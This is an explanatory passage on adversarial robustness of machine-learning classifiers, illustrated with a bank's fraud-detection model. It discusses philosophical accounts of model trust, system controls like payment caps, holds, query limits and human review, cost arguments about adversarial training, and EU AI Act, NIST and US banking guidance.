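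The mathematical distance may also bear little relation to what attackers can do. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that diagnoses Covid from chest X-rays. Nearly every pixel may change if a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, even though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the distance between the copy and the original is zero, although the situations are very different. Likewise, a thief who switches to telephone fraud doesn't alter a payment, so no certificate for the online model applies.

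Developers often report the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly with a certificate. That share is a form of held-out accuracy, so it may fall if thieves start sending kinds of payment that were rare in the test set.

### Which shifts a model has to withstand

No model can withstand every possible change, so several philosophers have tried to say how much robustness is enough. Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong.

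Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. This hardly matters in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but in a hospital with many, even a correct Covid diagnosis isn't knowledge, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS, and the model would have given the same answer. Safety therefore depends on where people use the model as well as on the model.

Vandenburgh requires models to resist only the adversarial attacks that are likely where people use them. Even people don't resist every attack, since someone could fool a zoo visitor by painting a mule to look like a zebra. An organisation can meet this standard by keeping attackers away from the model's inputs. Where it can't, as with posts on social media, the model itself may have to be robust.

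Banks can't keep thieves from sending payments, so they face attacks routinely. In the payment example, about one accepted payment in 5,000 is fraudulent, so an error is unlikely for a typical payment. But if a fraud ring discovers that the model always accepts small transfers at noon, an error becomes a real possibility for each of those transfers, including the honest ones. Vandenburgh's account explains why this matters even when overall accuracy barely changes. The bank can't learn from it which shifts to expect, so it still has to predict what thieves will do.

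Grote and colleagues describe a less demanding view from the philosopher Stefan Buijsman. On this view, an output can be justified if the model is reliable in a local range of similar circumstances, as long as the range is wide enough to rule out the model being right by accident. A bank could apply this by checking the model's accuracy on payments like the one in question. But it would have far fewer labels for each kind of payment, so its margin of error would be much wider. Thieves would also look for the kinds of payment with the fewest labels.

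Computational reliabilism, which Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations, looks beyond the model. According to Grote and colleagues, its supporters ask for four safeguards:

- formal checks and good results on benchmarks
- tests under varied conditions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of relevant experts

Grote and colleagues object that deep learning lacks the theory needed for strong formal checks. They also argue that expert judgement and a history of use are good evidence only in a field with settled standards, and that introducing a model can unsettle those standards. Judges, for example, disagree about how much to rely on algorithmic risk estimates.

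The longer a fraud model works well, the more time and reason thieves have to study it. Three years of good results are strong evidence about a model that reads X-rays in a stable hospital, but weaker evidence about a fraud model unless the bank also knows how hard thieves tried to evade it during those years.

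## Keeping a system safe when its model's accuracy cannot be trusted

A bank can limit how much thieves steal even if it does not know how accurate its fraud model still is. To do so, it needs rules that apply to every payment, including the ones the model accepts.

### Payment caps and holding periods

Suppose the bank caps online payments at $500 each and allows three payments a day from each account. A thief who takes over an account can then steal at most $1,500 a day from it, whether the model's recall is 90% or zero. More generally,

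loss per account ≤ cap per payment × payments per day × days until the bank freezes the account

The model still affects losses below this limit. If it catches 90% of the thief's payments, the average loss from three attempts a day is $150. If thieves learn to evade the model, the loss rises to at most $1,500.

The cap on the number of payments matters as much as the cap on their size, because thieves can split a large transfer into small ones. Both caps have to cover telephone transfers too, or thieves will switch to the telephone. They also fail if a thief with the customer's password can raise them, or if a scammer can talk the customer into raising them. Caps don't limit how many accounts are stolen, so a bank with 1,000 stolen accounts could still lose $1.5 million a day. The main drawback of caps is that honest customers need another way to pay a $2,000 deposit.

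A holding period delays a payment so the customer or the bank has time to cancel it. If the bank freezes a stolen account after three days, the caps alone limit the loss to $4,500. A one-day hold reduces this to $3,000, because the bank can still cancel the third day's payments. A three-day hold would reduce it to zero.

The right length for a hold depends on how quickly people notice fraud. In the credit-card system described earlier, the bank blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour, so a one-hour hold would have achieved little. Longer holds annoy customers who have urgent bills, so many banks would probably hold only payments to new recipients. Even a week-long hold is too short for a romance scam that the victim doesn't recognise for months.

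### Limits on queries

Limiting how often people can try the model makes it harder for attackers to learn what gets past it. If the bank allowed three payments a day from each account, the thief who found its secret payment limit in ten attempts would need four days, but a thief with four stolen accounts could find it in one day.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) measured how easily a defender can detect such probing. They attacked an image classifier with a method that uses only the classifier's outputs. Against a version hardened by adversarial training, the attack needed an average of 72 queries to succeed. They then added a detector that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it nearly matches any of them. The detector caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials and raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images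 and voice commands.

The attacker could get around the detector by sending harmless queries between the real ones. With 35 harmless queries in each gap, the attack succeeded in 23 of 100 trials instead of 13, and with longer gaps it succeeded almost every time. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who guesses the gap wrongly gets caught. They also acknowledge that an attacker could use harmless queries to train a copy of the model and then attack the copy in private.

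A detector that flags almost identical submissions may do worse on payments than on photographs. Two people rarely submit almost identical photographs, but many customers pay the same rent to the same landlord every month. Strict limits on attempts also lock out honest customers who mistype their card number.

### A second check and human review

A second check can stop frauds that the model misses, as long as it relies on different evidence. Suppose the model misses 10% of frauds and a confirmation call to the customer misses 20%. If the two fail independently, only 2% of frauds get past both. If the call tends to miss the same frauds as the model, up to 10% get past both. Even if thieves learn to evade the model completely, the call still stops 80% of frauds, provided the bank also calls about payments that the model accepts.

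Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a Chinese tax office that relied on facial recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters fooled the system with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given each one a cryptographic key. A better face detector would still have left the office relying on images of faces.

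Every extra check takes up customers' time, and a confirmation call does little against scams.

Human review can correct the model's mistakes, but only for the payments that people see. In the payment example, the model flags 11,780 payments a month, and reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 12 full-time investigators. Reviewing all one million payments would take more than 1,000 investigators. The bank could instead have its staff review every payment above a fixed amount, which would include large frauds that the model missed. This still wouldn't put a firm limit on losses, because investigators make mistakes too.

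Review also gets harder as a system grows. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the difficulty of expanding human monitoring during rapid rollouts as one of the main obstacles. It cites a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems.

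### The case against hardening the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need to harden the model itself, for example through adversarial training. They recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting who can use the model, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of predictions.

Their argument rests on a simple comparison of costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about other cases. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

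z = A · p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, hardening it is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. Hardened models usually lose accuracy because they give up patterns that help with prediction but are easy for attackers to exploit.

Training costs make hardening even less attractive. Raff and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Suppose hardening costs an extra $1 million and, despite lowering accuracy from 95% to 94.5%, prevents a net 0.45 errors per 100 cases. If each error costs $10, the organisation needs about 22 million cases to recover the $1 million.

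Raff and colleagues also think attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of making tiny changes to a scan, and malware authors can buy tools that disguise their programs. Attacks work less well when the attacker doesn't know the model. In one study they cite, attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

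Researchers who reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks thought ordinary measures would have been enough in most of them. One exception was Cylance's antivirus product. Attackers could take apart their own copies, find text that the product associated with harmless programs and paste that text into malware. Cylance couldn't control what people did with their copies, so a hardened model was one of the few workable defences.

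### Exemptions and objections

Raff and colleagues exempt three kinds of organisation from their general advice: governments, companies whose models other businesses build into their own products, and organisations, such as banks, that offer attackers a large reward. They advise all three to assess their risks, harden the models most at risk and change the processes around those models.

Raff and colleagues say that even other organisations should plan for hardening in the long run. As a company fixes its ordinary security weaknesses, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

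The break-even figure also depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the hardened model in Raff and colleagues' example breaks even at an accuracy of 86.3% instead of 94.05%, and at 100 times the cost it breaks even at 47.3%. They acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. Many organisations outside banking may face similar costs.

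The formula also treats p as fixed, although attackers choose how often to attack. An organisation that sees few attacks this year may see many next year if someone finds a profitable method or AI agents make finding one easier. Raff and colleagues first made their argument in 2023, when far fewer attackers could delegate that search to an AI system.

Random checks help an organisation keep its estimate of p up to date. If staff check 1,000 random predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that p was below about 0.3%. This assumes that they can recognise an attack, and it applies only to the period they checked.

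Raff and colleagues' evidence is also fairly thin, because they chose the values for different kinds of attack using their own judgement and didn't run an experiment comparing hardened models with other controls. On the other hand, the formula favours hardening in one respect, because it assumes that a hardened model resists attacks as well as it handles ordinary cases, when adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training.

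Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in a widely used software library either changed the model or filtered its inputs. They attribute this to researchers testing each defence as if the model stood alone and attackers could query it freely. Real systems can also log attempts, slow users down and block accounts.

A defence can be useful without being perfect. But a bank still needs adaptive attackers to test its caps, detectors and confirmation calls together, because thieves will look for gaps between them. If an attacker can evade a query detector by waiting long enough, the bank should treat the detector as a way to gain time.

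### What a safety claim should state

"98.98% accurate" doesn't tell anyone whether the payment model is safe to use. A useful claim also states the threat model, the base rate, the test period, where the labels came from and how old they were, how hard testers tried to evade the model, and when the claim stops being valid. With some invented details, the bank's claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | What the bank states |
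|---|---|
| Result | On 1,000,000 online payments, the model caught 90% of frauds (give or take 3 points) and flagged 1% of legitimate payments. Its precision was 15.3% and its accuracy 98.98%. |
| Base rate | 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. |
| Test period | March 2026. The training data ended in December 2025. |
| Labels | Customers' complaints, investigations and calls about blocked payments, up to the end of September 2026. |
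| Threat model | Thieves with stolen passwords or card details, who choose the amount, time and recipient and see only whether a payment goes through. The claim excludes telephone transfers, dishonest staff and customers tricked into paying. |
| Attacker effort | Two testers who knew the model's features spent ten days trying to disguise payments. Their best disguise reduced recall to 40%. |
| End of validity | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the bank changes the model, adds a payment channel or finds seven or more frauds in a monthly audit of 10,000 accepted payments. |

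The row on attacker effort may change a reader's mind more than any other row. A manager who sees only the 90% may decide to remove the payment caps, but probably wouldn't after also seeing the 40%. If the testers had found no way past the model, the ten days they spent would still matter, because ten days of failed attempts are much stronger evidence that the model is hard to evade than one afternoon of them.

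If the bank waits six months for better labels, the claim will describe older fraud; waiting has the same drawback in training. The bank could publish a figure earlier, marked as provisional, and correct it later.

The audit threshold lets the bank reject the claim before its end date. At 90% recall, about 0.5% of audits find seven or more frauds, but if recall falls to 60%, about 70% do. The bank can detect a fall in recall more reliably by auditing more payments.

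A claim this detailed could also help thieves, so the bank could give the full version to its managers and supervisors and publish a shorter one. It can safely tell everyone that a stolen account can lose at most $1,500 a day through online payments. That limit still holds after the rest of the claim has expired.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. They must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions.

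Article 15 doesn't specify which measures to use or what level is appropriate. It also doesn't require a base rate, a test period or the age of the labels, so a figure like 98.98% might satisfy the duty to declare accuracy. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually narrow the choice.

The article requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. They decide which attackers to plan for and how much testing to do. The article also allows them to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so they can use controls outside the model.

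The EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can also shift the distribution of its data. This can happen even if the model is never updated, for example when people learn how to raise their credit scores. Such cases may fall under developers' more general duty to make systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people.

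None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's loan model would have to comply, but its payment model probably wouldn't.

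### What American guidance asks for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's voluntary guidance on attacks, classifies them by type and discusses defences and their limitations. NIST planned to update it every year, but the March 2025 edition is still current. The guidance gives developers a shared vocabulary for writing a threat model, but they have to decide for themselves which attacks are likely and how much resistance is enough.

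NIST is also preparing more practical lists of security controls. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for models that make predictions, which includes threat modelling, penetration testing, continuous monitoring and fail-safe procedures. Its two examples are predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants, so it would have to be adapted for fraud detection. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline for these models in October 2026. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027.

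Rao and colleagues describe problems with monitoring but don't prescribe a method. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and focused mainly on generative AI. Participants reported that they lacked trusted standards, good ground truth and agreed thresholds for action. Some didn't know what to do after detecting an anomaly. An organisation that follows the report will know which questions to ask, but it will have to choose its own measures, schedule and response.

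Banks have more specific guidance. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 rules on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes good practice as validating a model before first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards. Tests may include data from a later period than the training data. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring the model more closely. People with enough expertise, independence and influence to get changes made should challenge the model throughout its life.

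The guidance leaves the thresholds, the frequency of checks and the choice of tests to the bank. It advises banks to watch for changes in products, clients and market conditions, among other things, but the list doesn't mention people adapting to the model. The guidance also doesn't treat simple fixed rules as models, so it wouldn't cover a $500 payment cap.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, states that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and the regulators plan to ask banks how they use both.
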